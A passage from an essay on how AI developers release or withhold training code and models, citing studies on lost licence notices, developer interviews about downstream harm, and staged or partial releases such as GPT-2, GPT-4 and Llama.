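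Restrictions can also get lost as people pass files along. Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 chains from datasets through models to applications. Among models with a permissive label, 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text. Where a model had complete notices, only 5.75 per cent of the applications built on it kept them. These licences require little more than a copy of the text and a credit, so a list of forbidden uses would probably be kept no more often. Training tools may keep their licence terms more often than models do, because 74.2 per cent of the applications on GitHub had their own licence text and copyright notice in order.

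A licence clause that restricts use would mostly bind people who read licences. A university's lawyers might turn down a library with vague restrictions, while a military institute that trains models in secret could ignore them.

### What developers think they owe

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, interviewed contributors to an open-source tool for making deepfakes, fake videos that put one person's face on another's body. Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, shaped how they saw their responsibility. Many thought they could not control how people used the tool once it was public, and that somebody else would have built it anyway. They had more influence over the project's community, where they could refuse to help people with abusive aims.

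A year later, Widder and Nafus reported interviews with 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*. The engineers often did not think it was their job to answer questions about downstream harm, and tended to leave them to people earlier or later in the chain. Someone who writes a training library is near the start of that chain, so she could easily leave every such question to the people who train the models.

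Interviews with a few dozen people can show how developers reason, but not how common that reasoning is. Neither study was about sanctions or export controls, where a developer can be fined regardless of what she believes her responsibilities are. The deepfake contributors' practice is still informative because they distinguished between leaving code open to everyone and helping a particular person, as the Linux project later did under legal pressure.

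Opinion about how open AI should be is also less settled than the definitions suggest. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) treats openness as a matter of degree, and a foreword warns that requiring developers to open all the code, data and weights could increase misuse. The research included a survey of 37 people. The report covers AI for public benefit, and only some of the people consulted develop software, so it is weak evidence of what developers of training tools think.

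### Releasing less

A developer who dislikes both extremes can delay a release or release only part of the work. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It published a small version in February, larger ones in stages, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Delaying publication has since become a way to protect a commercial lead. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. In the earlier example, an embargo of that length would have eliminated the Chinese company's entire gain, because a rival would have published an equivalent by the time it ended. The embargo would also have made every university wait six months.

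Other developers publish a model's weights but withhold the code that trained it. Paris and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models as an example of models that developers call open while withholding such parts. Withholding the code keeps users from training a new model with it, which could appeal to someone who worries about training by restricted parties, though those parties can still train the released model further. The researcher can't do this because the training code is all she has to release.

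A researcher could still describe her results without releasing the method. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in March 2023, reporting test scores but nothing about the model's size, hardware, data or training method. It cited competition and safety, but outsiders could not tell how much each mattered, because both led to the same omissions. A laboratory that mainly wanted to keep a method from dangerous users could share it privately with safety researchers, which would make less sense if it mainly wanted to stay ahead of rivals.

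Companies still publish AI research, though less than before. Google published *Decoupled DiLoCo* a year after the reported embargo. Huawei and Zhipu have published longer accounts of how they trained Pangu Ultra and GLM-5 than OpenAI did for GPT-4. So on some questions, a restricted company can learn more from another restricted company than from the leading American laboratories.
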